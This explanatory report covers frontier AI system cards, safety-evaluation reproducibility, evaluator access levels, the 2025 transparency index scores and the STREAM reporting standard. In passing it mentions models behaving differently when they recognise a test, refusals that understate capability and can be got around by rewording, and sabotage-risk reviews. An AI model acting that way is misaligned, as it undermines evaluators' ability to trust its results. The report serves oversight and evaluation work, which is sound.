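# Model documentation, published safety evaluations and third-party assessment of frontier AI

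## What developers publish, who checks it, and what reproducibility means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build them. When these companies release a model, they usually publish a document that describes it and gives the results of safety evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities (such as breaking into computer networks), test for harmful tendencies (such as deceiving users), or test safeguards. The companies also let some outsiders test the model, sometimes before its public release, and a few outsiders read records that the public never sees.

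Governments, insurers and business customers use model documentation and safety evaluations to make decisions. Much of this material comes from the company selling the model, so it matters whether anyone else can rerun the tests, check the claims or help assess the risk. Current practices differ widely in how much of this they allow.

### Four kinds of document

The oldest kind of document is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record to accompany any released machine-learning model. Their main worry was unequal performance. Companies were using models in hiring, medicine and policing with very little documentation, and faults were discovered only when they affected people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, for example, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face.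 The proposed card has nine sections, including basic details, intended uses, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Results broken down by group are the most important part, because a good overall score can hide a bad one for, say, older women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted buyers, regulators and the people affected by a model to be able to see whether it suited a purpose. They added that a card need not reveal proprietary training methods, and the format does not require developers to release everything an outsider would need to rerun the tests.

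Frontier developers now mostly publish system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as descriptions of the properties and risk profile of an AI system, meaning the model together with the filters, tools and standing instructions around it. Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, and many model cards cover the whole system. A frontier system card has to justify a release as well as help people choose a suitable model, which was the purpose of Mitchell's card. It reports what the company tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. Details of how the company reached the results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

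A safety framework, which comes earlier in the process, is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve leading companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), though developers' average transparency score fell that year. The newest kind of document, the risk report, is a written argument about how much risk a company's models and practices pose. A list of test results can inform it but cannot replace it. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 commits the company to publishing risk reports with few passages redacted and to giving outside reviewers a fuller private version.

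Whether a reader can check a claim depends as much on the kind of statement as on the kind of document. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive statements, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as a claim that the model is safe enough or that the safeguards are adequate. System cards contain both, often in neighbouring sentences, and the normative statements need far more support.

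### The parts of a safety evaluation

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that "the model stays below the threshold for severe cyber capability". The developer, the model and every number in this example are invented. The claim rests on a test with eight parts, and to reproduce it, a second team would need something from the developer for each part.

| Part of the evaluation | In the invented test | What a second team needs |
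|---|---|---|
| Task set: the problems for the model to solve | 40 hacking problems, from a weak password to a simulated company network | The problems, their solutions and the simulated machines |
| Checkpoint: a saved version of the model from one point in training | A version from three weeks before release, which refuses many harmful requests | Access to that same version, under a fixed identifier |
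| Elicitation: the means of drawing out the model's best performance | One standard prompt, a command line, a two-hour limit, no extra training | Prompts, tools, time and computing budget, sampling settings |
| Harness: the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and records its actions | An in-house program | The code, or a description exact enough to rebuild it |
| Number of runs | One attempt per task | The count, the outcome of each run and the rule for combining them |
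| Grader: the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded | A second AI model, which reads the record of each attempt | That model, its instructions and a comparison with human marks |
| Human baseline: how people do on the same tasks | Five professionals, who solved 24 tasks on average | Their experience, tools and time limit |
| Threshold: the result at which the company's policy requires action | 20 of 40 tasks, or 50 per cent | The figure, the reason for it and the date when the company fixed it |

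A developer might publish only one sentence about an evaluation, stating that the model solved 12 tasks, or 30 per cent. Real disclosures can be nearly as brief. Vishwarupe and colleagues list the materials needed to judge five common types of safety claim, including summaries of red-team exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They report that developers almost never publish the protocol for these exercises or the rationale for their thresholds.

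Some of the secrecy has a reason, because working solutions to hard hacking problems could help attackers, and public tasks may end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil the test. But developers can share materials with a second team without making them public. For papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose making public release the default and giving a confidential panel any material that is too risky to publish. If even the panel cannot see the material, researchers could still mention the result in their paper, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold.

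### Repeating, reproducing, replicating, verifying

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives badges to papers whose results others have checked. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is repeatable if the same researchers can reliably get it again, reproducible if an independent group gets it using the original authors' materials, and replicable if an independent group gets it using materials it developed entirely on its own. In the invented case, the developer shows repeatability if it runs its 40 tasks again next week and still finds about 12 solutions. A university team reproduces the result if it also finds about 12 using the developer's tasks, checkpoint and harness. A government laboratory replicates the finding if it writes 60 hacking tasks of its own, builds its own harness and still finds the model well short of the threshold.

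"About 12" should be read with care because a language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs rarely match. *Reproducible Research* (2020), a retrospective on the subject, treats reproducibility as leaving no room for real variation, and in its strictest form results must match to the last bit. That standard suits a fixed statistical analysis better than a frontier model. ACM's fuller definition asks for agreement "with stated precision", which someone has to state. Suppose the invented model always solves ten of the tasks, never solves another ten, and has a one-in-ten chance at each of the remaining twenty. On average it solves 12, and about 99 reruns in 100 will land between 10 and 15. A second team that counts 14 has not refuted the first result, but neither team could know that without knowing the spread.

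Older work on the subject may use "reproducible" and "replicable" differently. ACM itself swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020, on the advice of a standards organisation, to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found three habits across disciplines: some authors treat the words as synonyms, some use "reproduce" for rerunning the original data and code, and some use "replicate" for that. She traces the usage ACM has now adopted to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his doctoral students to leave their work so that a colleague could rebuild every figure with a single command. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, points out that laboratory scientists had long used "reproducibility" to mean agreement between measurements from different laboratories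 with different equipment. Both papers predate the swap, so they quote ACM's old wording.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* describes verifiability as whether an outsider can validate a claim using only the information released alongside it. A result can be reproducible but hard to verify. If the invented developer lends its checkpoint and tasks to one university team under a confidentiality agreement, and the team also gets 12, the result is reproducible, but everyone else still has only the sentence in the system card and the team's word for it.

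### A sound result under an unsound conclusion

The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, in its old vocabulary, described rerunning a result with the authors' own materials as "a weak form of reproducibility". In the invented claim, for example, the university team could have every item in the table and confirm the 12 solutions without establishing that the model stays below the threshold for severe cyber capability.

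The result may well not hold for attackers, because the test allowed one attempt per task and an attacker can keep trying. With a one-in-ten chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Ten attempts at each task would therefore raise the expected number of solutions to 10 + (20 × 0.65), which is 23 of 40, or 58 per cent, putting the same model above the threshold on the same tasks. The developer drew a conclusion about attackers from a test that did not resemble what attackers do, although neither team made an arithmetical mistake or misreported anything.

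Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose the model refuses to attempt eight of the ten tasks it never solves. The grader marks these as failures, but a refusal doesn't show that the model can't do the task, and a user who gets around it by rewording the request may get the model's full capability. The task set could also be misleading if 40 self-contained puzzles have little to do with attacking a real network over several weeks.

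The conclusion can also go beyond what the developer tested. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, where the assessor is right about one component but wrong about the overall risk. One of their examples is configuration drift, where a company later connects the same checkpoint to a new tool or loosens a filter, and the old score no longer describes the product. Another is portfolio blindness, where assessors examine the well-behaved flagship but overlook an internal version with broader permissions. The invented test used a checkpoint from three weeks before release, so its result may not describe the released model either.

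A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models when the models believe nobody is watching.

A faithful rerun repeats all of these faults. Replication does somewhat better, because a laboratory that writes its own tasks and chooses its own number of attempts may notice that the result changes, although a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other. Plesser cites a stricter standard, inferential reproducibility, a term that the methodologist Steven Goodman and colleagues introduced in 2016. It requires that others reach the same conclusion, either from an independent replication or from a reanalysis of the original study. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the task to asking what someone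 is claiming, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. The invented system card includes only the claim.

Evaluations still have value despite these problems. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit research group, told NPR that their results are still among the industry's best evidence on safety. A missing protocol also does not show that a model is dangerous. The invented claim might be true, but the reader cannot check it without the protocol.

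### Levels of access

How much an outsider can find out about a model depends first on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time. A developer can provide plenty of one and little of the others.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the same service any customer gets after release. Most evaluators have nothing more, according to Brundage and colleagues. When testing the invented claim, they could learn whether the finished product helps a hacker who asks plainly, but filters would block many of their tasks, and usage limits might prevent enough runs for a reliable estimate. If the model is dangerous, they would find out too late to affect the release.

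At the next level of access, the developer lets assessors use the model before release with its safeguards removed. It may offer a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and may switch off the classifiers, which are programs that screen inputs and outputs. It can also provide earlier checkpoints and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An assessor can then tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, which would settle the question of the eight refused tasks. This is still black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, because the assessor only sends inputs and reads outputs.

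White-box access lets assessors examine a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity while it works, and retrain it towards any goal they choose. They can then look for capabilities that ordinary questioning fails to bring out. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, or further training on the assessor's own data. Researchers don't all use these labels the same way. Charnock and colleagues put the chain of thought under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same month, use it as an example of grey-box access. The phrase "grey-box testing" in a system card therefore means little without a list of what the assessors had.

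Companies have reason to be cautious about giving assessors more access. Someone with a model's next-word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and someone with deeper access might steal the model or leak a way around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting assessors work through a controlled interface or on the premises. They concede that some of the privacy-preserving tools for this are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

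Assessors can learn things from internal documents that no amount of testing would reveal. For the invented claim, the documents would show when the company set the 50 per cent threshold and whether it ran other tests that came out worse. The depth of access varies widely. Some developers give only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Fuller access includes complete internal reports with transcripts of every run, and Brundage and colleagues would add board minutes, records of computing use and interviews with staff. An embedded assessor has the deepest access, working inside the developer for weeks or months with its internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind in September 2026, according to NPR.

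Each of these levels is worth less when the assessor has little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In a week, an assessor can run existing tasks but has little time to design new ones, fix a broken test harness or repeat a failed run.

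Two scales are meant as a shorthand for all this. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels describe what the assessor received, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They range from AAL-1, a few weeks or months of work on one system that relies largely on what the company says, to AAL-4, continuous checking that would catch a company actively trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

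### The assessors, and what they do together

Some of the best-known assessors are government bodies. The AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States both test models before release. Among the non-profits, METR is prominent in evaluation generally, SecureBio works on biological risks, Redwood Research works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, and Palisade Research works on what those systems can do. Commercial firms also take part, and the consultancy Accenture supplies Anthropic's embedded assessors. Academic researchers contribute tests and criticism.

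All of these are third parties in that they are outside the developer, but they are not necessarily independent of it. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to other firms.

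Collaborative risk analysis means that several organisations pool tests, data or judgement to work out how dangerous a model or practice is. For example, a developer might supply a model checkpoint and a government institute its own hacking tasks, and the two would compare results before release. Brundage and colleagues credit similar government testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Developers can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Such testers have deep technical skill but are also competitors.

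In a shared incident investigation, the developer gives outsiders access to its logs after something has gone wrong, and they reconstruct what the system did and which safeguards failed. This provides evidence about a model in actual use, which an invented test cannot provide.

The last form is outside review of a risk report. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Such a reviewer reads the argument and the evidence, including parts that are not public, and judges whether the evidence supports the argument, possibly without rerunning any tests. A reviewer of the invented claim might well ask why the developer allowed only one attempt per task. The university team had no reason to ask this, because it was only trying to match the figure of 12.

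## Studies that score how much developers document

The easiest way to study model documentation is to read what companies publish and count what they disclose. Researchers need no special access and can apply the same checklist to every developer. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and several other universities has published three times since 2023. A foundation model is any large model that other products build on, so the index covers more than frontier models.

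### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about one flagship model from each company. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), sorts the indicators into three groups. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover how people use the model and how the company polices that use. Every indicator is worth one point, so disclosing the water used in training earns as much as disclosing the results of risk tests.

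The team has changed how it gathers evidence with each edition. In 2023 it searched for public information itself. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 developers did. For the 2025 edition the team contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to write a report. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. The team wrote reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out, using its own searches and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4.

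Two researchers then score every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company has a week to make a first reply to its draft scores, and in many cases this led to long email exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators on average, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort its staff put into the index.

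### The December 2025 scores

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. The paper truncates this to 40, and the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the December 2025 scores.

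| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 | n/a | Index team |
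| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 | n/a | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 | n/a | Index team |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | n/a | Index team |

The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risk when they build on it. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. IBM benefited from sample answers, which the team supplied for the first time, and copied their format almost throughout. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all finished in the bottom half even though they publish their models' weights.

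Companies disclosed the least about training data. On average, they earned 15 per cent of the available points for describing its size, languages and subject matter or letting outsiders see it. They earned 25 per cent on usage data, 26 per cent on computing power and 29 per cent on the model's impact after release. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about the environmental cost of training. By contrast, companies earned about 70 per cent for the details of a model's release and for rules on acceptable use.

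Companies have reasons for withholding information about training. Several face copyright lawsuits over their data. Google told the team that its computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. IBM nevertheless earned all 34 upstream points, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a company in its position. IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million in total, so it may have less to protect.

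### What a point is worth

In the 2025 scores, companies did much better at reporting safety evaluation results than at letting others reproduce them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts behind them. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM's risk tests met the index's standard for reproducibility. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards work, but none released enough to reproduce it. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

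Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the gap between capability tests and risk tests. Good capability scores help sell a model, whereas injured customers may be able to use published risks in a lawsuit.

The index's standard for reproducibility is public code and prompts. Those are only some of the eight parts that a second team needs. The team might still lack the exact checkpoint, the outcome of each run, the human baseline or the reason for the threshold. IBM's case is better than most because anyone can download Granite and run the tests on it. But IBM earned its point for releasing the materials, which doesn't show that anyone has rerun the tests and got the same numbers.

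A company can earn some points with even less, by stating that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the supplier that does. Writer earned a point for saying that its model cost $7 million to $8 million, but the scoring procedure doesn't include checking whether such statements are true. A zero is more useful than a point to someone who wants to rerun a test. If a company has published neither code nor prompts, outsiders can't reproduce its evaluation from public materials, but a point doesn't establish that they can.

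### How much of the fall is real

Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 comes from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions, calculated from the published scores, fell roughly 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, which pulled the overall average down to 41. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024.

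The remaining 6 points are also hard to interpret, because the team changed most of the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", while under the new rules it has to say which capabilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as those that now require only the five largest data sources. Wan and colleagues did not score the 2025 documents under the 2024 rules, so nobody can say how much of the 6 points is a real loss of transparency. Stanford University (2025) gave the change of criteria as a caveat when it announced the results.

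Scores also depend on how the index team gathered evidence. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own reports, but in 2025 the team had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's. Across the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25, partly because companies can use a report to release previously unpublished information. In 2024 they did this on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of that year's rise from 37 to 58. But the companies that declined to write reports also seem to be less open generally. On six indicators where any disclosure would already have to be public, such as whether the model's weights are available, they averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for companies that wrote reports.

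The average for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only about 2 points, from 56 to 54, because large gains at IBM and Writer almost cancelled out falls at the other five.

Wan and colleagues make the cleanest comparison, using the same companies and the same nine indicators, but they report examples rather than a score. They found that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Meta gave the type and number of chips it used for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and total hours of use without the number of chips. Mistral's change was larger, because its flagship went from a model that anyone could download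 to a closed one.

These examples show that some companies now publish less than they did, but not how common this is. The 17-point drop is a poor measure of growing secrecy. Companies have clearly become less willing to take part, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the wording of any indicator. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, and in 2025 only 30 per cent did.

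Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises the 2026 AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field. The article reports the same drop from 58 to 40 and attributes it to the transparency index, so the AI Index is not a second measurement of the drop. The article also says that developers release most models without the code used to build them, which limits what outside teams can reproduce.

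### How xAI scored both 14 and 80

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), published in the same month as the 2025 index, reported very different results from an automated scoring system. For each item on a checklist, the system searches the public web, and three language models decide by majority vote whether the documentation is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. On the transparency index, xAI had tied for last place with 14 points and Meta had 31.

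The two checklists weight topics differently. The Atlas gives 45 per cent of its marks for documentation of serious risks and safety evaluations, 15 per cent for training data, and 5 per cent for hardware, software and energy use together. A company could leave out the last two sections and still score 80. The Atlas also gives marks for facts that nearly any release announcement contains, such as the developer's name and the release date. On the transparency index, a company that discloses nothing upstream can score at most 66, or 54 if it also discloses nothing about usage and impact.

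But the weights can't be the whole explanation, because xAI also did badly on safety in the index. It earned none of the ten points for risks and safeguards built into the model. Its 14 points came from its computing provider, capability tests, release practices, policies on behaviour and use, and downstream safeguards (protections in finished products and guidance for developers). With documents like those, it should also have lost most of the Atlas's 45 marks for risk and safety.

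A more likely reason is that xAI had published more by the time Mamirov and colleagues looked. The index scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the model card for Grok 4.1, dated November 2025, and say it concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. But they don't list the 50 models they scored, so it isn't certain which version of Grok received the 80 per cent score.

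Developers can also earn credit more easily under the Atlas than under the index. The Atlas gives some credit for a superficial mention, while the index gives either one point or none. The Atlas has no item on whether an outsider could rerun a test, so a developer could earn full marks for a detailed account of its jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) while keeping every prompt secret.

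Mamirov and colleagues report no check of their three language models' scores against those of human scorers. The text of their paper says the checklist has 23 subsections, but the table of weights lists 36. Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent with human researchers. The agent found useful information that the humans had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and telling the difference often took an expert. If all three of the Atlas's models accept such material, the majority vote will not correct the mistake and the score will be too high.

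The index's score of 14 is the better-supported measure of what xAI disclosed about Grok 3. The Atlas's score of 80 suggests that xAI disclosed much more about safety in its later documents, but the exact score deserves little weight.

Automated scoring may still be useful for finding gaps across many models, where an error on one model matters less. The Atlas's 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points on documentation of tests for deceptive behaviour, 124 on tests for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 on child-safety tests. Inconsistent layouts make such gaps harder to find. In a separate sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

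### Cards that came late or not at all

A completeness score gives little indication of whether a document was available when people started using the model. In 2025, at least three prominent models came out without a system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, calling it its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still hadn't published a model card, and that critics saw this as breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a six-page card. It told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version became generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager".

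Google explained that the release was only a preview. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google's policy was to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, once the family was generally available. People could therefore use a preview before the full report existed. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also compared the lengths of model cards. OpenAI's joint card for its o3 and o4-mini models had about 31 pages, 16 of them on the most serious risks. Length is a crude measure, but a six-page card has little room for the details of even one evaluation.

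In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The model outperformed some of its rivals at programming, but a spokesperson said that it was not a frontier model and so would not get one. OpenAI's explanation depends on the word "frontier", as Google's depends on "preview", and each company decides when its term applies.

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported that the company claimed to have run its own evaluations but had given no details. Readers could not tell which dangers xAI had tested for, let alone check the results. By November it had published a card for Grok 4.1.

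Similar reports from 2026 are hard to find, but that is only weak evidence that companies have improved. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Without a numerical threshold, a reader who learns that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking problems can't tell whether the policy required the company to act.

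## Audits of whether a reported safety evaluation could be rerun

Company-wide scores show which subjects a company documents, but rerunning a safety test requires the details of that test. Some researchers have checked documents one claim at a time. Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether they could be verified from what the developers had released with them. On a six-field rubric, only 21 per cent of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

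Most failures came from ambiguous wording, missing details of the test protocol, or no access to what the developer used in the test. The invented hacking claim has all three faults. For example, it doesn't define "severe cyber capability". Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address these failures. Developers can fix the first two by writing more, but to fix the third they have to share what they used.

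The 21 per cent figure is rough. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 33 per cent. Claims from the same document probably share faults, which would make the real uncertainty larger. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it covers claims about performance and reliability as well as safety.

A larger audit also found safety claims hard to check. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Overall, 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported and 20.1 per cent had no support. For safety claims, the figures were 26.3 and 28.1 per cent. These results are not directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because a claim can be well supported even if an outsider lacks the information to validate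 it.

Audits like these depend on judgement, since two readers may disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous. For *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), one person scored all 12 papers in a single pass, and the paper describes the result as a pilot that needs 50 to 100 papers and a second scorer. It also found that several of the benchmark papers named a commercial model without giving the date of the test. Companies can change the model behind a name, so a second team might unknowingly test a different one.

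Developers could make many claims easier to check by publishing the model's answer to every test question. A reader could then recompute the average, mark the answers again and see which questions the model failed. This seems to be rare in at least one neighbouring field. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims about models that developers have shrunk to run more cheaply. It found that none of 16 eligible sources had released such answers for the relevant tasks.

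### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. It leaves out red-team exercises, as well as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. The team started from a checklist one member had written, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

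STREAM has 28 items. A developer gets half a point for an item by reporting the minimum, and a full point by also reporting all or most of the additional details.

| Item | Minimum | Added for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | | |
| What the test measures | The capability, the type of attacker and the route to harm | Why the test is suitable, and its main limits |
| What a score would mean | Whether it could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Score ranges, reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
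| Sample question | One question and answer, with redactions if necessary | Whether it is typical of the test |
| **Test and grading** | | |
| Size | Number of questions | How the developer chose them, if they come from a longer test |
| Format | Type of answer, such as multiple choice | Unusual scoring, and changes to the designer's method |
| Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
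| Human grading process | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human graders' agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| AI grader | Base model | Any modifications |
| AI grading process | Instructions and basis for marks | A sample prompt, and how the developer combined repeated marks |
| Check on the AI grader | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another AI grader | A statistic, or a reason for not checking |
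| **Elicitation** | | |
| Model version | Which version, and whether it matches the released one | Estimated difference in capability, if it doesn't match |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
| Methods | Prompts, sampling, tools and supporting software | Detailed account, with limits on time or text and sampling settings |
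| **Model's results** | | |
| Score | Suitable summary, such as the mean or maximum | Clearly labelled figures, and why the developer chose them |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar | Number of runs |
| Other conditions | Results with, say, different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there are none | Summary figures, or a reason for not testing |
| **Comparison with people** | | |
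| Participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment |
| Their scores | Suitable summary | Uncertainty, and differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time and resources allowed | Incentives, and time they actually took |
| **If there is no such comparison** | | |
| Reason | A brief justification | Supporting details |
| Substitute | Another way to interpret the score | Why it is valid, and its main uncertainties |
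| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion | Judgement of capability and risk, and its effect on decisions | How much each test contributed, and other evidence |
| What would have changed it | The results or other evidence | Whether the developer registered this in advance |
| Forecast | Likely improvement over the next few months | Reasons, and when a model might reach an important threshold |
| Time for review | Some statement of how long staff had before release | A rough figure |
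| Disagreements | Whether there were any | A summary, and how the company handled them |

Some of these items cover known ways a score can mislead. AI graders can favour answers from models in their own family. Human experts with too little time or motivation may score poorly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always reveal its best performance. McCaslin and colleagues cite two OpenAI tests in which the version with safeguards did better, possibly because training the model not to refuse had damaged its abilities.

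STREAM covers all eight parts of an evaluation that a second team would need, but it mostly requires only descriptions of them. A developer can get full marks by providing one sample question and naming a checkpoint, but a second team would need the whole test and access to that checkpoint. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let others repeat a test if the model, software or questions are private. The standard is more useful for judging how the developer ran a test than for rerunning it.

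A weak test can still earn high marks. For example, a developer that never checked its AI grader can get the full point by briefly explaining why it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have enough information to recognise a weak test, and they warn against using the marks to decide whether a model is safe.

### Three system cards from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each benchmark separately and counted 23 criteria, apparently treating alternatives, such as human and AI grading, as one criterion.

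| System card | Criteria at least partly met | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures |
| o3 | 8 of 22 that applied | Long-form questions on biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 that applied | Its best-reported benchmark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 that applied | Its best-reported benchmarks |

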